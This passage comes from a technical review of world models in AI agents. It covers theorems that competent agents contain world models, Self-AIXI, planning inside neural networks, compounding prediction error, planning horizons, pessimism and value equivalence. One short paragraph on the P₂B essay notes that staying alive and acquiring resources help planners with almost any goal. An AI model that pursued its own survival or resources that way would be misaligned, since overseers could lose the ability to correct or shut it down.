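If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time. The condition applies to every goal up to depth n, but it does not restrict how the agent works or what data it learned from.

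The proof uses either-or goals to recover the probabilities the agent has learned. Take the robot whose wheels sometimes slip, and suppose we want to know how often "forward" moves it to the next cell.

1. Give the robot a choice between two goals, which it makes with its first action. Over ten attempts at going forward from a certain cell, it must either succeed at most r times or succeed more than r times.
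2. Repeat this for every r from 0 to 9.
3. Find the value of r at which the robot's choice changes.

The robot can return to the cell between attempts, but it can't change the odds of slipping. If "forward" works with probability 0.9, the chance of more than eight successes in ten attempts is about 0.74, so the robot should choose that goal when r is 8. When r is 9, it would need ten successes, which has a probability of only 0.35, so it should switch to the other goal. We can work out from this switch alone that the probability of moving forward is between about 0.84 and 0.93. With a hundred attempts, the range narrows to 0.894 to 0.904.

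A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 can sometimes choose the less likely goal, but only if the two chances are nearly equal (between about 0.47 and 0.53). This blurs the switching point slightly. The general bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

where P is the true probability of a given result and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.37 at n = 5, 0.11 at n = 50 and 0.03 at n = 500. An agent that can manage only short sequences of subgoals may therefore have a very crude model, but one that can manage long sequences must have an accurate one. This is true even of an agent with a high failure rate. With δ = 0.9 the agent may achieve as little as a tenth of the best possible success rate, but at n = 500 the error is still at most 0.10.

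The bound is weaker for rare events. With δ = 0.1 and n = 50, the error for a result with probability 0.01 can be as large as 0.02, so an agent could treat the result as impossible and still meet the condition. A competent agent's model may therefore leave out unlikely accidents.

Agents with only immediate goals don't need a world model. Suppose the robot only ever has to open the door with its next action, and the key is more likely to work than force. The robot will always use the key, whether the chances of success are 0.95 for the key and 0.6 for force, or 0.5 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues proved in general that an agent can be perfect at such goals while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Brooks's position could therefore still hold, at least for agents that never have to look beyond the next step.

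They also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those trained on longer records were competent at deeper goals. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the method still recovered accurate models. This suggests that the method may also work on agents with uneven abilities, although the test environment was very small.

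Pursuing new goals also requires less knowledge than coping with a changed world. Suppose a warning light and a motor fault always appear together. The robot can plan using the probability that both will appear, without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know this if someone disconnected the light. Richens and Everitt had earlier shown that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model.

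### Agents that act at random, see little or know only part of the world

The theorem's assumptions exclude most real agents, which often act partly at random and rarely see the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions. For the extended result to hold, an agent that acts at random must have a failure rate below one half. Otherwise it could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin, which would achieve at least half of the best success rate but reveal nothing about which goal it considers more likely.

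The extension to limited observation is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, the agent can eventually reach the right cell by wandering at random. The only choice that matters is the first action, which commits it to one of the two goals. To choose well, it has to know how likely the result is, even if it never sees whether the result occurred.

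Cifuentes points out that the theorem depends on defining goals in terms of the true state of the world. An agent that only has to bring about certain observations may not need a model of what causes them. The goals also have no deadline. If the agent had to achieve them quickly, the theorem might not hold, because wandering would no longer be the best strategy. So the theorem applies less clearly to agents with poor sensors and limited time.

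Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals the agent must be competent at. The agent only needs to be offered a choice between two simple sequences, such as a run of successful moves and a run of slips. If "forward" works with probability 0.9, a perfect agent prefers 21 successes in a row to a single slip, because 0.9²¹ is about 0.109 and a slip has a probability of 0.1. It doesn't prefer 22 successes, because 0.9²² is about 0.098. We can infer from these two choices that "forward" works with a probability between about 0.897 and 0.901.

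Even so, no realistic agent is good at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that choose their action from the current state and goal alone. They prove that if such an agent is imperfect, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, at which it does worse than that rate allows. Even an agent that does only 1% worse than the best agent at each of 230 subgoals ends up with about a tenth of the best agent's success rate.

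Lu and colleagues therefore consider one transition at a time, meaning one combination of a state, an action and a result. If the agent does well at goals that depend only on this transition, with a failure rate below one half, then its estimate for that transition satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n+1)(1−2δ)) + δP(1−P) / (1−2δ)

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives about 0.14 at n = 5 and 0.04 at n = 50, which is much tighter than the earlier bound. At n = 500 both bounds are about 0.03. Beyond that, the new bound hardly improves, because its second term doesn't depend on n.

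Such local guarantees suit tasks where success depends on a few critical steps. A program that shops online has to log in and submit the order correctly, but it can be wrong about pages it never visits. Lu and colleagues proved that, outside the certified transitions, any model recovered from the agent's behaviour must differ noticeably from the real world. Their certification procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of steps that we already understand.

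### Replacing planning with learned responses

All these results concern the information that an agent's policy contains. Richens and colleagues state that their results don't show that the agent uses this information to plan. A huge table listing the best action for every history and goal would contain a world model in their sense, but looking up an entry isn't planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) presents policies and predictive models as two ways of using the same knowledge, because both can be derived from one joint distribution over actions and future observations.

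Elliot Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI in 2023 to do without most of the planning in AIXI, the idealised agent that searches over all its future actions. Self-AIXI has a model of its environment and a model of its own behaviour. It chooses the action

a = argmax Q(h, a)

where h is the history so far and Q(h, a) is the total reward it expects if it takes action a now and then behaves as its self-model predicts. With five possible actions it compares five numbers, however far ahead the rewards lie.

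Self-AIXI improves gradually. When it finds an action that is better than its usual behaviour, it takes that action, and its self-model learns to predict it in future. The next time Self-AIXI compares actions, it assumes that it will behave better later on. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI under suitable assumptions, but that it has to explore enough to learn an accurate model of its environment.

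This doesn't always work. Suppose the robot usually drives up and down a corridor for a small reward, worth 0.1 in total, and has to take several unusual steps to fetch the key. Fetching the key and opening the door would be worth 0.855. But if the self-model gives only a 1% chance that the robot will continue towards the key after the first step, that step is worth less than 0.01. So the robot stays in the corridor, and its self-model then assigns an even higher probability to it always staying there. AIXI would consider the whole route and fetch the key.

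*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that agents of this kind can fail in this way for any fixed number of planning steps. For each number, there is a computable environment and a prior for which the agent never comes to match a planner with an unlimited horizon. Looking ten steps ahead instead of one would help the robot only if ten steps were enough to reach something it already valued.

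The original argument for Self-AIXI also had a gap. It assumed that the policies the self-model considers include the agent's own, but gave no example of a set of policies for which this is true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) addresses this with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult it. The paper also suggests that Self-AIXI resembles human planning, because people make plans without knowing for certain what they will later do.

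AIQI, the reward-predicting agent designed by Kim and Lee, also does without an environment model. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which is about agents that can take on many different goals. AIQI has one source of reward, and it can learn which actions lead to more of it without learning the probability of everything else that might happen. If the reward changed, its old predictions might be useless, whereas an agent with a world model could still use it to evaluate actions against the new goal.

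A chess program can play very well using learned responses alone. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters to estimate how good each legal move is. It plays the move with the highest estimate and doesn't search through possible continuations. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level.

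But the training data came from Stockfish, a chess program that does search. Stockfish evaluated the moves in ten million games, and the network learned to reproduce its evaluations. So Stockfish had done much of the planning before the network played its first game. The network also had trouble finishing some games it was clearly winning. When several moves had nearly a 100% chance of winning, it could switch between them without making progress, because it had no plan to follow from one move to the next.

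### Planning inside a network

A network that runs no search program may still do something like planning internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, with its usual search turned off. On selected puzzles, they could predict the network's best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92% accuracy. Changing the activity linked to the squares of those future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move.

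Bush and colleagues found more detailed evidence in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The network learned from rewards by trial and error, and nobody trained it to predict the next state or gave it a search procedure.

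They first trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity. The probes' task was to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would later step onto it, or the direction in which the player would later push a box off it. The probes could recover whole routes before the player had followed them. Over successive rounds of calculation, the network extended these routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and changed those that wouldn't work.

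A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's activity directly. When they inserted the pattern for a different route, the player often took that route. The network also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to calculate before the first move, as one would expect if it was still improving its plan. This is good evidence that the network plans in a meaningful sense, although it comes from one kind of puzzle and a network designed to repeat its calculations many times.

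An agent might therefore plan even if it was trained without a model or has no search program. Its internal process depends on what it has learned, and its behaviour on familiar tasks may not be enough to tell whether it planned or recalled a response.

### One ability or many habits?

If learned responses can achieve some of what planning does, it is less clear what counts as planning. *P₂B: Plan to P₂B Better*, by Kumar and Kokotajlo, defines planning broadly enough to include both explicit comparison of predicted results and collections of heuristics that produce similar behaviour with less calculation. By this definition, the chess network plans even if it never considers a future position.

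Some researchers regard planning as central to agency because planners can improve their own planning. For example, a person walking through a building can look up from their phone to see the door better, and then time their reach for the handle. A planner can also notice that its model is poor and try to improve it. Gathering information, acquiring resources and staying alive help an agent plan or carry out its plans later, so they are useful for almost any goal.

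In the discussion of *P₂B*, one reader objected that an optimal policy stored as a table would still keep itself alive and gather resources, but couldn't improve its planning. Another replied that if the table acts like a planner, it counts as one under the definition. That definition makes the claim that agents are planners hard to refute, and Kumar and Kokotajlo accept that their main claim may be close to true by definition. They also suspect that replacing calculation with heuristics usually narrows the range of environments in which a system behaves like a planner, which is easier to test.

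A very different view is that human planning is a collection of behaviours that people learn from one another, rather than a single ability. For example, many students near the end of school start to look at universities because everyone around them does, not because they are comparing possible futures. Habits that lead to success bring status, so other people copy them, and over many generations a culture accumulates habits that look like the work of a general planner.

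Supporters of this view argue that people would find it hard to learn long-term planning from experience alone. If someone orders a cake and it arrives a week later, the pleasure comes long after the order, and the brain has to work out which of many earlier actions caused it. Copying someone who already orders cakes avoids this problem.

But a world model avoids it too. Someone who learns that a bakery needs a week's notice can order a birthday cake on time without having waited for one before. They may have learned this from other people, but they still have to combine it with the date of the birthday and work backwards. The social view also relies heavily on introspection, and people may not be able to observe how they reach their decisions. So social learning probably explains many of people's routines and much of what they know about planning, but it doesn't rule out a general ability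 to combine what they know.

The two views differ most on unfamiliar goals. Separate habits should fail when a task requires a combination that nobody has taught, while a general planner should often succeed. If a collection of habits did succeed at enough new multi-step goals, the theorem of Richens and colleagues would imply that it contained a world model, wherever the habits came from. Even an unprecedented achievement like the Moon landing doesn't settle whether planning is one ability or many, because the engineers who planned it also used routines they had learned from others, including calculations, checklists and rehearsals.

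## How do small prediction errors add up over a long plan?

Even a capable agent's world model is slightly wrong. To evaluate a long plan, a planner uses the model to predict the state after the first action, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the second, and so on. The resulting simulated future is called a rollout. An early mistake therefore affects every later prediction, and each step can add a mistake of its own. This growth in error, known as compounding error, can ruin a long forecast even when the one-step error, the model's error about the next step alone, is small.

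### How much of the predicted future is right

Suppose "forward" moves the robot to the next cell with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in place, but the robot's model predicts probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09. The overlap between the true and predicted distributions is the sum, over all possible next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities, which here is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99. Researchers usually state the error as ε, the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities over all next states. Here ε is 0.02, because the prediction is 0.01 too high for moving and 0.01 too low for staying. Since ε counts the misplaced probability twice, the overlap after one step is 1 − ε/2.

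Now imagine a real robot and a simulated one that start in the same state and follow the same policy. We can link their random outcomes so that they move to the same state with probability at least 1 − ε/2. If they do, they face the next step together, with at least the same chance of staying together. So the probability that they have never separated after t steps is at least

(1 − ε/2)^t

and the true and predicted futures overlap by at least this much. With ε = 0.02, the overlap is at least 0.89 after the twelve actions of the key puzzle. The guarantee falls to about one half after 69 steps and to 0.05 after 300.

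Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the same result algebraically. They contrast it with the cruder method of adding up the errors, which allows the model to misplace another ε/2 of the probability at every step. By that method, the model could have misplaced all of the probability after 100 steps and 300% of it after 300, which is impossible.

### From probabilities to values

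If every reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the highest possible value is 1/(1−γ) = 100. Assume that the model knows the rewards exactly and errs only about what happens next. At step t it has misplaced at most 1 − (1−ε/2)^t of the probability, and this can change the expected reward at that step by at most the same amount. Adding up the discounted steps gives Lobel and Parr's bound on the value error:

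Σ γ^t (1 − (1−ε/2)^t) = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−ε/2))

The older bound is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration, published in 2002. In its usual modern form, it gives the same result as the cruder method of adding up errors:

Σ γ^t · tε/2 = γε / (2(1−γ)²)

For γ = 0.99, the two bounds are as follows.

| ε | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
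|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83 |

The bounds nearly agree for very small errors. But at ε = 0.02 the old bound already allows almost any error, and at ε = 0.1 it exceeds the highest possible value.

Lobel and Parr's bound is the lowest possible general bound, because one case reaches it. In that case, a machine earns 1 at every step and never breaks, and the model wrongly gives it a 1% chance of breaking for good at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the machine's true value is 100, but the model predicts about 50. The model's error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor to about 0.98.

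Errors about rewards matter much less than errors about next states. If the model predicts every next state correctly but is wrong by 0.01 about each reward, the value error is at most 1, because a wrong reward doesn't affect later predictions.

Lobel and Parr also bound the error for plans with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. With ε = 0.02, the predicted total can be wrong by up to 0.64 over 12 steps and 2.57 over 24. Doubling the length of the plan roughly quadruples the possible error, because there are twice as many steps and the prediction for each is, on average, about twice as far off. This pattern holds until the model has misplaced most of the probability.

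### What the errors cost the planner

A wrong estimate does harm only if it changes the planner's choice. Suppose one policy is worth 60 and another 50, and the model's estimate of each can be wrong by up to 5. If the model underestimates the better policy by 5 and overestimates the other by 5, both appear to be worth 55. The planner may then choose the worse policy and lose 10, which is twice the largest error. It can't lose more than that, because a policy that was more than 10 worse would still look worse.

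The same argument applies to any number of policies. A planner using the wrong model can undervalue the best policy by up to the value error and overvalue the policy it chooses by up to the same amount, so it loses at most twice the value error. With ε = 0.002, the planner loses at most 18 out of 100. With ε = 0.02, the limit is 99.5, which guarantees almost nothing.

These bounds describe worst cases. The value error reaches its bound only if the model confuses the highest-reward states with the lowest-reward ones and the predicted and actual futures never converge again. For the planner to lose twice as much, the model must also overestimate the chosen policy and underestimate the best one, each by the full bound. A robot that ends up one cell away from its predicted position can usually still reach the goal. The bounds can therefore show that a very accurate model is safe to plan with,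 but not that planning with a less accurate one will fail.

### When near misses count

Overlap is a poor measure of prediction error for continuous quantities such as position. If a robot arm will stop at exactly 100 cm and the model predicts exactly 101 cm, the prediction and the outcome don't overlap, just as if the model had predicted 500 cm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the robot arm, this distance is 1 cm if the model predicts 101 cm and 400 cm if it predicts 500 cm.

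How errors grow now depends on the dynamics. Let K be the largest factor by which a single step can stretch the distance between two states, known as the Lipschitz constant. If the one-step error is at most Δ, each step multiplies the existing error by at most K and adds at most Δ. After n steps, the error is at most

Δ (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

The table gives this limit for a one-step error of 1 cm.

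| K | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 50 cm | 1 m |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 11.6 m | 1.4 km |

Some systems shrink prediction errors over time. A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, so old errors fade and the total error stays limited. When a robot measures its progress across a flat floor by counting wheel turns, the errors add up. Other systems magnify errors. If a marble sits on top of a dome, a tiny error about its starting point can lead to a wrong prediction of which side it rolls down. Chaotic systems magnify small differences in this way throughout their motion.

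The value error has a similar bound:

γ K_R Δ / ((1−γ)(1−γK))

Here K_R is the most the reward can change per unit of distance. If that is 0.001 per centimetre, Δ is 1 cm and γ is 0.99, the value error is at most 0.9 for K = 0.9 and 9.9 for K = 1. The formula requires γK to be less than 1, so with γ = 0.99 it gives no guarantee once K reaches about 1.01. With γ = 0.9 it still applies for K = 1.1, because the discounting outweighs the stretching.

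Asadi and colleagues prove that both bounds are exact for systems with linear, deterministic dynamics, provided that rewards are also linear in the case of the value bound. In other systems the bounds can be far too high, because K describes the worst place in the environment. In their example of a robot on a grid, K is 2 because if two robots in neighbouring cells both try to move right and a wall blocks the one on the left, the distance between them doubles. The bound after twelve steps is therefore 4,095 times the one-step error, although the distance can double only next to a wall.

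K can be the constant of the real dynamics or of the model, whichever is smaller. Smoother models therefore have tighter error bounds, and Asadi and colleagues found in experiments that limiting a neural network's K can help. But a model can shrink the differences between states too much. *HaM-World* (2026), which presents a world model for controlling simulated robots, warns that repeated predictions can contract until different states merge. The planner can then no longer tell which action sequence is better.

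### How far ahead to look

If errors grow with every step, a planner might do better to ignore the distant future, even when distant rewards matter. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that this is often true. They distinguish the discount factor that defines success, γ_eval, from the one the planner uses, γ. The planner estimates the transition probabilities from data and then plans as if they were correct. With rewards between 0 and 1, its loss is at most

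[1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)] + 2c/(1−γ)²

where c = √(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n). The symbols have the following meanings.

- n is the number of times the data show each action in each state.
- |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.
- |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal for a planner with discount factor γ.
- δ is the probability that the bound fails.

The part in square brackets is the loss from being short-sighted. It falls as the planner looks further ahead, and reaches zero when γ equals γ_eval. The rest is the loss from an inaccurate model. This loss rises with the square of the planning horizon. If γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99, the horizon grows from 10 steps to 100 and the loss from model error rises at least a hundredfold.

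The best compromise depends on the amount of data. With h as the horizon 1/(1−γ) and |Π| fixed, the bound is lowest at h = 1/(4c). Since c is proportional to 1/√n, four times as much data doubles the best horizon. For a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, counting all 1,024 policies, the best horizon is about 10 steps when n is 10,000 and about 19 when n is 40,000. But the bound is very pessimistic. With γ_eval = 0.99 and n = 10,000, it allows a loss of 95 out of 100, so it is more useful for showing how the best horizon changes than for predicting the loss.

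Jiang and colleagues explain the effect as overfitting, in which a learner mistakes noise in its data for a real pattern. A planner with γ = 0 takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so if it knows the rewards and there are no ties, only one policy can look best. With a large enough γ, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies could be optimal, depending on the transition probabilities. There are then many more ways for errors in the estimated probabilities to make a bad policy look good.

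They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states, 2 actions and γ_eval = 0.99. For each problem they generated many data sets, each with 5 to 50 sequences of ten random actions. They estimated a model from each data set, found the best policy for that model at various values of γ, and evaluated the policy in the true environment. The best γ was on average between about 0.4 and 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of two or three steps instead of 100. The best γ rose with the amount of data in almost all the problems.

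Such short horizons probably work partly because, in the problems Jiang and colleagues built, each action leads at random to one of five states, so the effects of a choice fade quickly. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) derived a bound showing that a short horizon does little harm if actions have little influence on the next state, or if all states have similar values. They also found support for shorter horizons when the agent can't see the full state. In any problem with finitely many states and actions, the best policy also stops changing once the discount factor is high enough, so raising it further gains nothing even with a perfect model.

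A planner doesn't know the true environment, so it can't calculate its best horizon directly. Jiang and colleagues suggest cross-validation, which means planning with a model estimated from one part of the data and testing the policy on a model estimated from the rest. In their experiments, this came close to the best fixed γ for every amount of data. They also found the same pattern in a planner that had an exact model but could only sample a limited number of futures. It did best at an intermediate depth, which increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

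### Planning horizons in learned world models

*HaM-World* reports a similar test with a neural network. Its planner generates many action sequences and simulates each with the learned model. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted rewards to an estimate of the final state's value, and refines the best ones. It then carries out the first action and plans again. The standard horizon is 6 steps. The researchers varied only this horizon, using the same trained model. The table shows the scores on four control tasks.

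| Task | 6 steps | Best horizon | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 |
| Running | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 |
| Reaching a target with an arm | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 |

Planning 20 steps ahead took more than three times as long as planning 6 steps ahead and gave worse results on three of the four tasks. The score fell most on the finger task, by 86%. The model's prediction error on that task was 16 times as large after 20 steps as after 3. But the planner tried the same number of action sequences however far ahead it looked, and there are many more possible long sequences than short ones, so a less thorough search may explain part of the decline.

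A horizon can also be too short. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested planners on simulated robot-arm tasks. The planners looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought the predicted state closest to a target. In one test the researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. The success rate still fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five steps away to twenty. Judging by distance can fail here, as in the key puzzle, because the gripper may first have to move away from the target, for example to get into position before grasping.

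The learned model reached a 40% success rate with the twenty-step target, almost the same as the perfect simulator, so prediction error was not the main problem. For distant goals, five-step rollouts succeeded in at most 30% of attempts, while rollouts long enough to reach the goal succeeded in 47%. Alrasheed and colleagues conclude that planners need either longer rollouts or closer subgoals.

Planners like the one in *HaM-World* avoid this problem by estimating the value of everything after the rollout. But that estimate can also be wrong, and its errors matter more when the rollout is short. An error in the value after H steps contributes γ^H times its size to the plan's score. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this is 95% of the error after 5 steps but only 37% after 100. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) argues for long rollouts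 on this basis, and treats the overestimation caused by short ones as a separate problem from compounding error.

The best horizon depends on the model, the task and the quality of the final value estimate. *WIMLE* (2026), which presents a world model that accounts for its own uncertainty, uses rollouts of 1 to 8 steps depending on the task. On one difficult task, training remained stable with rollouts of up to 40 steps.

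### The planner looks for the model's mistakes

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and a plan can score highly either because it is good or because the model overestimates it. The highest of many noisy estimates is therefore usually too high, a bias that *Search or Scoring?* (2026) calls the optimizer's curse.

If a planner compares 100 plans that are all worth 50, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will average about 75. This does no harm, since the plans are equally good. But if the 100 plans are unfamiliar and worth only 40 each, and the planner also has a familiar plan that it correctly values at 60, it will choose an unfamiliar plan about 90% of the time and lose 20. With only 10 unfamiliar plans, this would happen about 21% of the time, so a more thorough search can make the result worse.

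A learned model is usually least accurate in situations that are rare in its training data, and searching over actions can lead the planner to them. *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares this to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. A planner can find similar errors even though it is only searching for high predicted rewards.

The effect isn't always severe. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the predicted return of plans with the return the agent received. The predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 with a horizon of 10 steps, depending on the planner, and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30 steps. The researchers had expected some overestimation because of how they trained the value estimate. They also suspected that planners using gradients, which show how to change each action to raise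 the predicted return, would exploit the model's errors more than planners that try random variations. They found no evidence of this for their combined method, although a purely gradient-based planner overestimated returns the most at the longer horizons.

### Pessimism and its price

The standard remedy, called pessimism, is to score each plan by a cautious lower estimate instead of the model's best guess. In the example, the planner could subtract two standard deviations, or 20 points, from each unfamiliar plan's score. The highest-scoring unfamiliar plan would then average about 45, below the familiar plan's 60, and the planner would choose wrongly about 0.3% of the time.

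The planner needs to know how uncertain its predictions are. One common method is to train several models and compare their predictions. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), strong disagreement suggests that the models are extrapolating beyond their training data. A planner can lower the score of such predictions or end the rollout there. But if the models share the same mistake, they agree and the planner gets no warning. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) argues more generally that a model's uncertainty fails as a signal of risk.

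A planner can also stay close to the behaviour in its data. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) uses a rule that gives each action a in situation x a probability proportional to

π_b(a | x) · exp(u(x, a)/β)

where π_b is the estimated probability of the action in the data, u is its predicted utility, and β sets the degree of caution. Suppose one action accounts for 99% of the data and has a predicted utility of 1, and another accounts for 1% and has a predicted utility of 3. With β = 1, the planner chooses the familiar action 93% of the time. With β = 0.25, it chooses the unfamiliar one 97% of the time. This rule doesn't need a separate estimate of uncertainty, but someone has to decide how far to trust the model.

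All these methods can make a planner reject good plans. If one of the unfamiliar plans were really worth 75, it would score about 55 after the deduction, and the planner would usually choose the familiar plan worth 60. If the planner learns only from its own experience, it may never discover this mistake, like the robot that kept forcing doors because it had never tried the key. Pessimism therefore makes most sense where mistakes have serious consequences or the agent can't collect new data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews uncertainty estimates, short rollouts and several other remedies, and concludes that none of them eliminates compounding error.

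## Does a more accurate model always make better plans?

A plan depends only on the predictions that could change the choice between actions. Suppose the room in the key puzzle has a ceiling lamp that flickers at random and affects nothing else. A world model that always predicts "on" is wrong half the time, so its guaranteed overlap with the true future falls to 0.5¹², or about 0.02%, over the twelve actions of the shortest route. Planning with it still gives the same route as planning with a perfect model. Another model might predict the lamp as well as possible but treat the locked door as open, and its plan would fail.

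### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea an exact form. Many planners evaluate an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of the state it leads to. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, one step of this calculation is

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

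Here a is the action that π takes in state s, r(s, a) is the expected reward for it, s′ is the next state, and E averages over the possible actions and next states. A learned model and the true environment may give different results. The model is value equivalent to the environment for a given set of policies and set of functions if the results agree for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that needs only those policies and functions loses nothing by using the model.

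Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0.8 or a state worth 0.2, but a model predicts that it always leads to a third state, worth 0.5. The prediction is wrong every time, yet it gives the action the correct expected value of 0.5. Now suppose the goal changes, so that the two real outcomes are worth 1 each and the predicted one is worth 0. The model gives the action a value of 0 instead of 1, and the planner may reject the best action available.

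The more functions a model has to get right, the fewer models qualify. In the key puzzle, which has 320 states, a full model needs 319 independent probabilities for each action in each state, and a single value function puts only one condition on them. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model has to be right for every policy and every function, only a perfect model qualifies. Similarly, an agent with one goal can leave most of the world out of its model, but a theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that an agent competent at many deep goals must have an accurate one.

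What a model leaves out matters most when it is too small to represent everything. Developers usually pick the model that gives the recorded transitions the highest probability. This method, called maximum likelihood, doesn't distinguish details that affect the plan from details that don't. Grimm and colleagues prove that developers who use it can therefore end up with a model that gets some of the needed values wrong, even if another model of the same kind would get them all right. They also fitted models of limited size to records of random behaviour on small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and tested the resulting policies in the true environment. Models fitted for value equivalence led to better policies than models fitted by maximum likelihood, especially when the size limit was strict.

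MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, had already shown that a similar approach can work on a large scale. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained its model to predict only the reward, the value of the position and the move a search would favour. The program turns the board into a list of numbers, updates this list for each imagined move, and searches through the results. The training does not require the numbers to describe the board. MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and it set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games. In Go, its model was as useful as a perfect one even in searches of 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than those used in training.

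*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's learned model evaluates policies poorly if they differ much from the ones that generated its training data. This limits how much planning can improve on what MuZero already does. The paper suggests that MuZero may succeed partly because its learned policy keeps the search close to familiar moves.

### Equal errors, unequal plans

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested how much planning depends on where a model's errors fall. They used a version of the key puzzle on an eight-by-eight grid, where the best route takes 11 to 13 steps and the agent is allowed 60. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six affect the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. The other six are distractions, such as a colour that stays fixed throughout an attempt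 and the position of an object that moves at random.

Forty-eight of the models used the true rules but added random noise to each prediction, with different amounts for the relevant and irrelevant numbers. Another seven were neural networks that learned from recorded moves. The planner searched up to four moves ahead, made the first move of the best sequence, and searched again from the true state.

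A model's total error is its squared error averaged over all twelve numbers and ten predicted steps. Its decision-relevant error counts only the six relevant numbers, each weighted by how much it affects the value of a state. Wang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each kind of error and how often the 55 models succeeded. A correlation of −1 would mean that models with less error always succeeded more often, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error.

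| Noise added to the predictions | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant numbers only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant numbers only, four times as strong | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |

The models with total errors of 0.151 and 0.152 have success rates 60 percentage points apart, while a model with twelve times as much total error plans well. This result is partly due to the experiment's design, because the planner never uses the irrelevant numbers. A planner that evaluated states from camera images might pick up irrelevant details and act on them.

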